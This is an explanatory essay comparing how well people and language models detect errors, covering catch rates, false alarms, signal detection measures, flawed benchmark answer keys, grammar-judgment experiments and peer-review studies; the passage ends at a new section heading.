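# Human and machine error-checking: whether people and language models differ in their ability to detect errors

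## What it means to catch an error, and how catching is measured

Error-checking means looking for mistakes in a text, calculation, program or argument. Editors, auditors, referees and code reviewers have long checked other people's work. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, have added two kinds of checking: people now have to check what models write, and people also give their own writing to models to check. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) mention in *FLAWS*, a test of how well models find errors in research papers, that AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, put model-written reviews beside human ones for its 2026 meeting. It is not settled whether people and models are equally good at finding errors, or whether any difference between them is one of degree or of kind. A difference of degree would mean that both have the same ability in different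 amounts, while a difference of kind would mean that one has an ability the other lacks and could not get from more of what it has.

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, which developers first tune on a very large body of writing so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then tune the numbers further, using people's ratings of answers and tasks whose answers a computer can verify.

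The first stage of training doesn't directly reward truth. A false sentence does well if it resembles what people write, and a made-up reference has an author, a journal and a year just as a real one does. Later tuning makes wrong answers rarer, but those that remain tend to be as competently written as the right ones. Human mistakes often show in the writing (a student who is confused about a proof usually writes a muddled one), but readers of model output mostly lack such signs. Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI* provides expert testimony about this difficulty, though not a measurement of it, quoting Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, on machine-made arguments that are wrong yet "difficult to distinguish from correct mathematical proofs".

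### Noticing, locating, reporting, correcting

"Catching" an error can mean noticing that something is wrong (error detection in the strict sense), locating the mistake, reporting it, or correcting it. An accountant who sees that the two sides of a balance sheet do not match has noticed an error, but she may need another hour to find the entry with two swapped digits. She may then decide that the amount is too small to report, or report it and correct it with the wrong figure.

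Experiments can measure these steps separately. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) built a set of 900 model answers, tested whether twelve then-current models could tell which answers contained an error, and examined the models' explanations by hand. Open-source models often gave the right verdict for a wrong reason. A study that counts only verdicts would count these verdicts as catches, even though anyone who acted on the explanation would look for the error in the wrong place. Xi and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a model scores only if it identifies the passage that contains the error.

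Reporting is the easiest step to overlook, because a checker that noticed an error and kept quiet looks the same from outside as one that noticed nothing. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, came with a few public samples, the first of which contained a formula that made no sense. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the reader who pointed this out remarks that apparently nobody had reported it before, and the problem's author confirms the mistake. Other mathematicians may have read the formula without seeing the fault, or they may have seen it and not bothered to write.

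The errors a checker reports also depend on the instructions it is given. In a 2023 experiment described by Xi and colleagues, Liu and Shah gave models 13 short papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 struggled to identify the errors when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked to look for errors. Because the model was the same in both cases, its score when asked for a review understated its ability to find errors.

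### Who checks whom

People and models can each write the work or check it, which gives four pairings, and each can also check its own work (self-checking). People check people in ordinary peer review. People checked a model's work in First Proof, a test of machine-written solutions to hard problems. Harvard FAS reports that two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. A model checks a person when an author asks a chatbot to go over a draft, and a model checks a model in the experiment by Kamoi and colleagues. Some tests mix the pairings, such as *FLAWS*, in which models inserted errors into papers written by human researchers.

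Scores from different pairings of checker and writer are not directly comparable. If a person catches 60% of a model's mistakes and a model catches 40% of a person's, they have checked different material with different mistakes in it, and probably for very different lengths of time. A fair comparison gives both checkers the same items and the same instructions.

### The measures

Three numbers describe the checker's performance. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of errors in the material that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A fourth number, the base rate, is how common errors are in the material.

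Take 100 statements, 5 of them wrong, and a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct statements. It makes 4 true flags (80% of 5) and, on average, 9.5 false ones (10% of 95). Precision is 4 out of 13.5, or about 30%. So a checker with a respectable catch rate and a modest false alarm rate is wrong more than twice as often as it is right when it raises a flag. Now let only 1 statement in the 100 be wrong. The checker is exactly as able as before, but it makes 0.8 true flags for every 9.9 false ones, and precision falls to about 7%. In general, with base rate $b$, catch rate $c$ and false alarm rate $f$,

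$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,f}$$

(The sum assumes that the catch rate stays put as errors grow rarer, and for human checkers it may not.)

A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of errors. In the set that Kamoi and colleagues built, between 62% and 81% of the answers contain an error, depending on the task and on which model wrote them. At the 62% rate, the checker from the example would have a precision of about 93%, and a program that flagged every answer would still reach 62%. Both figures would be lower for a newspaper article or a tax return, where most sentences or entries are correct.

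The catch rate has a weakness of its own, which is that anyone can raise it by flagging more. Psychologists deal with this by separating sensitivity, how well a checker tells wrong items from right ones, from readiness to flag, how little suspicion it takes before the checker raises a flag. In signal detection theory, the standard account, each item leaves the checker with some amount of suspicion. Wrong items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the checker flags whatever lies above a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks:

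$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the checker in the example $d'$ is about 2.1. Suppose that it becomes more cautious, with no change in sensitivity, until it wrongly flags only 1% of correct statements. Its catch rate drops from 80% to 42%, and its precision on the 100 statements with 5 errors rises from 30% to about 69%. If it becomes more liberal and wrongly flags 30%, it catches about 95% of the errors and precision sinks to 14%. Someone who saw only the catch rates, 42% and 95%, would take these for a poor checker and an excellent one.

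*FLAWS* shows the same effect in real models. Each model lists passages that may contain an error, most likely first, and Xi and colleagues count a hit if the planted error is among the first three, or among the first ten. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, found 19.2% of the errors with three guesses and 39.1% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three guesses (15.7% against 12.6%) but fewer with ten (19.8% against 21.5%). The gaps are small and newer models have since replaced all of these, but which of the two is the better checker depends on how many wrong guesses the reader will accept. If GPT-5 lists ten passages every time and each hit takes up one place on the list, about 4 in 100 of its flags point to the planted error.

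Human graders also have thresholds. The First Proof team considered a proof basically correct if its flaws were minor, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Two referees who see the same flaws can still disagree about which ones are minor.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Computing a catch rate requires knowing where all the errors are, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Xi and colleagues started with papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They used only those that first appeared online after January 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages to invalidate one of a paper's central claims, then filtered out trivial changes, leaving 713 pairs of a paper and an error.

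They did not use natural errors, the ones that authors make unprompted, because authors who withdraw a paper often leave a note that does not name the exact mistake, and the paper may contain others. Comments on PubPeer, a website where readers dispute published papers, can also come from misreading the paper. Another team went through such material by hand and collected 91 errors from 83 papers.

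Kamoi and colleagues argue that planted errors cannot test error detection in realistic settings, and there are good reasons for concern. A natural error in a published paper has already got past the author, co-authors and referees, so it is likely to be a kind that careful readers miss, while a planted error has had no such screening. A planted error may also clash with the rest of the paper, which its authors wrote around the original claim, so a checker can find it by looking for a contradiction, without understanding the science. On the other hand, an error that a model designs to be hard to spot could be subtler than the mistakes people usually make. Planted errors could therefore be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, and there is no known rule for converting a score on one into a score on the other.

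Kamoi and colleagues studied 900 answers containing natural errors, which GPT-4 and Llama 2 made while doing requested tasks. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours labelling the answers. The researchers chose tasks that would trip the models up, so the set is partly artificial and has a high base rate of errors. They found that top models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, caught very few of the errors, and that every model did much worse than people. These results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models several times.

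### When the answer key is wrong

Checkers are scored by comparing their flags with an answer key, which can also contain errors. In *FLAWS*, a model that flags a genuine mistake already in the original paper gets no credit, and the flag may use up a place on the model's list. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly to make such cases rarer. Two audits in 2026 tested how rare they are in carefully vetted material.

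Over 60 mathematicians wrote the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and other experts reviewed each one before it was included. Checks of random samples then gave an error rate of around 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives 7% for the original release, counting fatally ambiguous statements and faults in the answer key or answer-checking script. On 11 May 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that Epoch's later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and put off publishing new scores until people had thoroughly reviewed the set.

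The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. The ranking of the models stayed much the same and scores rose for all of them, as expected if faulty answer keys had caused right answers to be marked wrong.

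So the early estimates were too low by a factor of six or more. The sampling had the same weakness as the vetting, because reviewers can only count the errors they notice. The result is good evidence that model-assisted review can find mistakes that expert vetting missed, but it does not give the model's catch rate or false alarm rate. Epoch does not name the model in its notices or say how many flags the human reviewers rejected, and the final 42% comes from the model and the reviewers working together.

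The other audit, which began with human reviewers, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports. A model solves a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 by having three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to weed out unfair tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-verified every problem they flagged. They found material faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

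Most of these were tests that reject correct solutions. One task fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. Another describes one bug but tests for fixes to three. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% should not be applied to the whole set, but the 82 or so faulty tasks already make up 16% of the 500. Engineers found the faults, and the model's failures determined which tasks they checked. The second group of engineers may have been more sensitive than the first, or only more willing to flag tasks; the published figures are not enough to tell which. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. If the second-hand account in NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* is accurate, a later audit found about 30% of the successor's 731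 public tasks broken as well.

A faulty answer key lowers the scores of the best checkers most. Suppose the key for 100 statements lists 5 errors and overlooks 3 more. A perfect checker flags all 8, but the experimenters count the 3 unlisted errors as false alarms and record a precision of 62.5%. A mediocre checker that misses the same 3 errors as the people who wrote the key receives no such penalty.

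Mathematicians have a partial remedy in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. Its guarantee holds only if the problem is stated correctly in code. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that Epoch had an AI translate 18 of the statements in a set of 68 Lean problems, and warns that errors may exist. A proof in code may also fail to match the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version that passed the computer's check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with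 two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the proof in the code, and someone still has to check the one in the paper.

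## The case for a difference in kind

The idea that people and models differ in kind usually starts from mistakes that look absurd. A chatbot recommends putting glue on pizza, and any reader sees at once that this is wrong, although nothing in the answer marks it as doubtful. At its strongest, the argument from such cases goes like this:

1. Some of the mistakes that language models make are absurd, and ordinary people recognise them at once, without expert knowledge.
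2. Language models do not reliably recognise such mistakes, either in their own text or in text that people write.
3. Larger models score better, but the failure remains.
4. If people and models had the same ability in different amounts, the weaker checker would still catch the easiest mistakes, and a large enough increase would close the gap.
5. People therefore have an ability that models lack.

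No single author seems to make all of these claims, so this version combines the work of several. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, come closest. They infer from models' failures on ungrammatical sentences that the models lack an internal mechanism, though their test sentences are more tricky than absurd. The claim about the weaker checker connects the evidence to the conclusion, but most of these authors don't state it. Whether that claim is true is a separate question from whether the evidence holds up.

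### Mistakes that no person would make

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that model mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, much more than in their frequency or severity. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, make more of them when tired, and often admit to not knowing. Their mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. Schneier and Sanders think that model mistakes are scattered, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and will sound equally confident either way. This matters for checking because existing safeguards assume the human pattern. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, but rotation wouldn't reduce the mistakes of a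 program that doesn't tire.

Schneier and Sanders describe this pattern without counting any errors. They concede that people, like models, give different answers when the wording of a question changes, as happens in opinion polls, and that people may also lose track of the middle of a long document, as some models do. Schneier and Sanders also suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. If that worked, training could change the weirdness, which we would not expect if the difference were one of kind.

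Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT as a checker of attraction errors, in which a verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject, as in "the key to the drawers are on the table". ChatGPT caught some and missed others, and its replies contained agreement errors of their own. It approved one sentence with the explanation that the verb "was" is in the past tense and agrees with the subject "sounds". Leivada and colleagues accept that an inattentive person might overlook the error, but they say that no person would defend the sentence in that way, and they call this a difference "in quality". ChatGPT also rejected acceptable sentences, including one about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it misread the socks as part of the meal.

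These examples come from a few conversations with one early model, and Leivada and colleagues compared them with their own sense of what a person would say. They show that models have made such errors, but not how common the errors were, and later models may not make them.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes the strongest claim. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), he writes that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating (producing plausible falsehoods), because it cannot represent truth, form beliefs or check its output against the world. If he is right, making models larger would not help, because they would still model only text. His evidence includes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. He reports that even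 when the ratings were similar, the models' explanations reflected patterns of wording, while people referred to outside facts, past events and experience.

How a model explains a rating is weak evidence of what it can represent. Two checkers could catch exactly the same errors and explain their judgments differently. A model connected to a search engine, or to a program that runs its code, can also compare at least some of its output with something outside its own text.

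The sociologist Harry Collins also focuses on where models get their information. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. Collins, Thorne and two other colleagues have since proposed a classification of model failures, which Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* presents as a more systematic way to assess AI systems. The classification traces 13 kinds of failure mainly to the model's sources of information, and one of its three groups consists of failures of reflexivity. Reflexivity usually means the capacity to examine one's own statements and assumptions, so a checker without it would have difficulty finding its own errors. The classification illustrates each failure with an example but doesn't measure how often errors are caught.

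### The grammar experiments

The best-developed experiments supporting this view are about grammar. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is well formed even if they can't state the rule, so grammar is a reasonable place to look for an ability that people have and models lack.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT between November 2022 and February 2023. They used 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions, and asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. They also asked 80 native speakers, each of whom judged the ten sentences for one construction, ten times per sentence.

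The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They answered "yes" about three quarters of the time, although "yes" was the right answer for only half the sentences. The newer GPT-3 version said "yes" 89% of the time. It accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and caught only between 8% and 19% of the ungrammatical ones. People did far better on the ungrammatical sentences and about as well as the models on the grammatical ones.

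Dentella and colleagues also calculated $d'$, because a high threshold can hide a checker's sensitivity. They got about 0.63, where guessing gives 0, so the models had a little sensitivity. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to grammaticality and called this a "qualitative mismatch" with human language, but that conclusion is stronger than the figure supports.

The models also changed their answer about a fifth of the time when a sentence was repeated. People changed their answers less often than the models did on ungrammatical sentences. They also became more accurate and consistent with repetition, while the models showed no general improvement.

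Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, interpreted the same material very differently. They pointed out that people had pressed one of two keys, C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply freely and the researchers coded their replies. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the human instructions word for word, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model but the oldest. Both GPT-3 versions still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants on Dentella's own answer key.

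They also doubted the answer key. It marks "themselves" as wrong when the word refers to one person, but many English speakers use it that way, and one group of participants accepted every sentence of that type. About 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical. If these people speak a slightly different English, some of the human "errors" aren't errors, and neither are some of the models'.

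### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Hu and colleagues' main objection was to asking the question at all. To answer it, a model has to apply the notion "grammatically correct" and turn the result into a yes or a no, and it might fail at this while handling the grammar itself perfectly well. They preferred to read the model's probabilities directly. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives a probability for the whole sentence. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm, called surprisal, because it adds up word by word:

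$$S(w_1 \dots w_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Each sentence had a partner that differed only in the point of grammar being tested (for example, "saved himself" and "saved themselves"). A model was scored as right if the grammatical sentence had the lower surprisal. The two GPT-3 versions, which had scored barely above chance when asked whether sentences were grammatical, now scored at or near 100% on all but one construction.

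The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "the letter that the clerk who the judge had fined was lost". That sentence lacks a verb saying what the clerk did with the letter. People also did badly on this construction, getting 47.1% right, slightly worse than guessing. Across the whole set, the less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

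In their 2024 paper, Dentella and colleagues reply that a probability is only a number, and that researchers, not the model, interpret it as a verdict on grammar. They add that if models are supposed to be human-like, a task that suits people should suit models too. Another, practical difficulty is that the method needs each sentence's partner for comparison, because a long sentence, or one with rare words, has a high surprisal even if it is well formed. When members of the original team looked for a single cut-off in Hu's figures to separate good sentences from bad, the best one sorted only about 60% correctly.

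Prompting is closer to real error-checking than the paired test is, because someone who gives a model a document does not supply a corrected version of every sentence and sees only what the model flags. But the argument for a difference in kind is about what models lack, and the paired test is good evidence that even the GPT-3 versions had information about most of these rules that did not show in their answers. That looks more like a failure to report errors than to register them, and training might well fix it.

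### Whether larger models close the gap

In the 2024 paper, published in PLoS ONE in 2025, Dentella and colleagues tested whether model size makes the difference. They compared Google's Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on four constructions that had given earlier models trouble. They used the same question as before and again asked it ten times per sentence. ChatGPT-4 got 80.3% right, compared with 76.1% for the people in the earlier experiment.

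ChatGPT-4 led because it accepted 93.5% of the correct sentences. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, so its catch rate works out at about 67%, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. People caught more than 67% of the errors, but given their overall average, they must also have rejected more than about 15% of the correct sentences. This pattern is consistent with checkers having different thresholds for calling a sentence wrong. ChatGPT-4's figures give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 2.0, whereas people's would be between 1.4 and 1.5 for any catch rate from 67% to 85%. This calculation is rough, since it pools people and sentences that may differ a lot. The higher human catch rate therefore does not show that people were more sensitive to the errors.

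Dentella and colleagues put more weight on stability. ChatGPT-4 changed its answer on 12.5% of repetitions and people changed theirs on 9.6%. If each answer were an independent draw, these rates would mean that ChatGPT-4 gave its preferred answer about 93% of the time and people gave theirs about 95% of the time, which is a smaller gap. Some of ChatGPT-4's changes may also come from a setting that makes chat programs pick their words partly at random. When the researchers counted only the majority answer for each sentence, people and ChatGPT-4 did not differ significantly in accuracy. The effect of repetition is harder to explain away. People improved on both kinds of sentence, while ChatGPT-4 improved on grammatical sentences and got slightly worse on ungrammatical ones.

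The authors think it "possible but unlikely" that scaling alone will fix the problem. Children, they argue, learn a language from far less material, with hardly any correction, and they connect words to things in the world. Models need enormous amounts of text and learn only its form. (Part of their evidence for what models see in training is ChatGPT-3.5's own description of it, which is weak evidence, because a model can produce a fluent account of its training whether or not the account is true.)

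The researchers' own results give some reason to expect the opposite. ChatGPT-4 was the only one of the three models to score above chance on ungrammatical sentences, and they tested it just seven months after ChatGPT-3.5. But the three models differ in training as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. The test materials were also online by the time the researchers tested ChatGPT-4, so they may have been in its training data.

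A bigger problem with using these experiments in the argument from absurd mistakes is that they are a poor test of mistakes that people see at once. People judged about a quarter of the sentences wrongly. One of the ungrammatical sentences, "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares.

### Newer models and harder sentences

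*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) is the most extensive recent test, covering 53 models and 30 languages. For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences meant to trick a model. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five mid-range models misjudged it and two other linguists agreed with its label. The researchers then kept the hardest 100 sentences for each language, half of which contained an error. A Finnish example from outside the scored set uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

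Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a checker's flags match the answer key. It is calculated from the counts of four outcomes: errors caught (TP), correct sentences passed (TN), false alarms (FP) and errors missed (FN).

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect checker scores 1 and guessing scores 0 on average. A checker that is always wrong scores −1. If half of the sentences contain errors, and $c$ and $f$ are the catch rate and false alarm rate, the formula reduces to

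$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c - f}{\sqrt{(c+f)(2-c-f)}}$$

so a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct sentences scores about 0.7. Flagging everything earns nothing, because $c$ and $f$ are then equal (strictly, the formula then divides by zero, and the researchers set the score to 0).

Even with each model in its best configuration, 29 of the 53 scored at or below chance. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached 0.36, which corresponds to judging about 68% of sentences correctly. The average model missed errors (56%) somewhat more often than it wrongly flagged correct sentences (46%). Accepting a sentence meant answering "yes" in Dentella's experiments but "no" here, so if the two results reflect the same tendency, it is a tendency to accept sentences rather than to say "yes".

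More computation helps most models but not all. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 to 0.18 when it reasoned at length before answering. The same kind of reasoning lowered Mistral Medium 3.5's score by 0.25 and Grok 4.20's by 0.23, although both got better at translation. Spending more does not reliably improve error-checking either. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $240 for the full grammar test and scored 0.17, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, on its minimal reasoning setting, scored 0.19 for about 23 cents. These results are probably the best recent support for the claim that the gap will not close just because models get more powerful, though price and reasoning time are only rough proxies for size.

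These low scores do not mean that current models are poor at grammar in general. Burkert and colleagues also gave five models 541 sentences that the linguists had approved but that were not used in the test. GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 on these, compared with −0.16 on the test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, compared with 0.36. The other three scored around 0.9. The researchers call these typical errors, but they included only sentences that at most one of the five mid-range models had got wrong, so the sample contains too many easy errors to be representative. Scores on a random sample of errors would presumably be somewhat lower.

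"Hard" in this test means hard for models. People may still find the same sentences easy, and the argument for a difference in kind depends on their doing so. Burkert and colleagues say that native speakers would catch the kinds of error that models miss, but they also say that many of the sentences are built around mistakes native speakers often make. The linguists who reviewed the sentences saw the label and an explanation of the error beside each one, so we can't infer from their agreement how many errors they would have caught unaided.

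## The case for a difference of degree

People who think the difference is one of degree reply that the argument from absurd mistakes compares models with an ideal checker rather than with real people. It depends on the assumption that a person would have caught the mistakes that models miss. In experiments, people also miss many errors, including simple ones in their own line of work, and nobody concludes that they lack the ability to detect errors.

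Suppose that understanding addition requires never getting a sum wrong. An ideal calculating program meets this standard. Language models fail it, and so does anyone who has ever added up a column of figures incorrectly.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies the standard at length. Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, is sceptical of human beings, and God, who made them, defends them. Iblis has met a person who couldn't work out that two things weighing a pound each weigh the same, apparently because the word "bricks" confused him. Others fail to see that the surgeon in a riddle could be somebody's mother. Iblis concludes that humans match superficial features of text and have no model of the world, and that scaling up chimpanzee brains has failed. People often make the same complaints about language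 models, and God's excuses are also familiar from that debate. He says, for example, that a human without a scratchpad can hold only about seven items in mind.

The dialogue is a joke, and Alexander picked the failures by hand, as people usually do when they collect absurd mistakes by models. It still weakens the inference from "fails an easy question" to "has no understanding", because the same inference would rule out human understanding. It does not establish that people and models differ only in degree. A short-sighted person and a blind person both miss road signs, but glasses help only the first. Supporting that view requires evidence of how well people detect errors, and there is a good deal of it.

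### How many errors people catch

Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheets at the University of Hawai'i, has collected research on how often people make errors and how often they find them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives a usual rate of 1 to 5 errors per 100 simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong.

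On finding errors, he had given somewhat different figures eight years earlier, as Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, shows. The catch rates from the two papers are:

| Material | Panko, 2008 | Panko, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier spelling errors (in 2008, those that leave a non-word, such as "ther") | 85–95% | 81% |
| Harder spelling errors (in 2008, those that make another word, such as "love" for "live") | about 70% | 66% |
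| Program code, one inspector | 40–60% | 20–40% |
| Program code, a group of inspectors | 70–80% | no figure |
| Spreadsheets, one inspector | 50–60% | 60% |

The figures for code differ widely, and newer experiments can't explain the drop, because the seven studies Panko cites for the lower range all date from 1978 to 1997. A safer estimate is that a lone inspector finds between a fifth and three fifths of the errors. At least in the studies behind the 2008 figures, people looked at every word, statement or formula, so skipping doesn't explain the errors they missed.

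The spreadsheet figure for 2016 is an average over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students each checked a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, under conditions meant to prevent haste, and found 63% of the errors. Professionals do not clearly do better. Panko describes a 2004 study by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. In an earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but caught no more errors.

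Panko compares two different measures when he infers that people are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In a spreadsheet with 100 formulas, 4 of them wrong, a checker who catches 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms judges 98.4 formulas correctly on average, and one who flags nothing judges 96 correctly. So the catch rates don't show that checking is harder than writing. They also come without false alarm rates, so we can't calculate the checkers' sensitivity or say how much more they would have caught by flagging more freely.

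Anderson's result counts against one claim in the argument for a difference in kind, that a weaker checker with the same ability would still catch the easiest mistakes. For each of the simplest errors, more than two in five developers missed it. Unless those developers all found nothing else, some of them missed an easy error but caught another that was no easier. People who share an ability evidently don't apply it consistently, so a checker can miss an easy error even if it has the ability to catch it.

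Panko's collection has no experiment with mistakes as glaring as a recommendation to put glue on pizza. A wrong spreadsheet formula, even a simple one, is less obvious. People would presumably catch nearly all of the glaring mistakes. The figures show that people miss some ordinary errors, but it remains open whether models miss glaring errors for the same reasons that people miss ordinary ones.

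### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Scientific journals rely on experts to catch errors before publication, and the BMJ, a leading medical journal, has twice tested how well its own reviewers do this. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight errors. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none. Knowing who had written the paper or having to sign their reports made no significant difference to how reviewers performed.

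In the larger experiment, which was part of a trial of training, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, 2008). The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

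(The best score in *FLAWS*, 39% with ten guesses, looks less feeble beside these, although the papers, the errors and the rules for counting a catch were all different.)

A low count in these experiments doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers missed the errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly received a doctored BMJ paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, printed with another under the names Greenhalgh and Wells, she recalls telling the editors that the paper was beyond repair, listing three fatal flaws and offering to supply more, but they never asked. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. Her score therefore reflects what she reported, and her rejection would have protected readers just as well as a complete list.

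This objection is serious, but it can't account for all of the misses. If reviewers typically stopped writing once they had enough to reject a paper, those who didn't reject it should have listed more errors, because they had no such reason to stop. Schroter and colleagues found the opposite. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out that its method of assigning patients to treatments at random was biased. Of those who did not reject it, fewer than 40% pointed this out, and as a group they also found fewer errors overall. Some reviewers may have noticed the bias and recommended the paper without mentioning it, but it is hard to imagine that many did.

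Planted errors may also differ from the ones authors make. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of natural errors, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Such deficiencies are usually omissions, such as not explaining how the researchers assigned patients to groups, and people are generally bad at noticing omissions. Still, the result gives no sign that the planted errors made reviewers look worse than they are.

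*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported the trial's main results. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after training, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Without a count of their mistaken objections, we cannot tell whether they had become better at detecting errors or just more willing to object.

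The training result counts against treating a persistent gap as evidence of a difference in kind. A short course and long experience both did little to bring people closer to the ideal checker. If that reasoning showed that models differ in kind from people, it would also show that people differ in kind from some better checker, which hardly anyone wants to claim. A gap can persist because the available training is poor or the task is long and dull.

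### Missing an error one has the knowledge to catch

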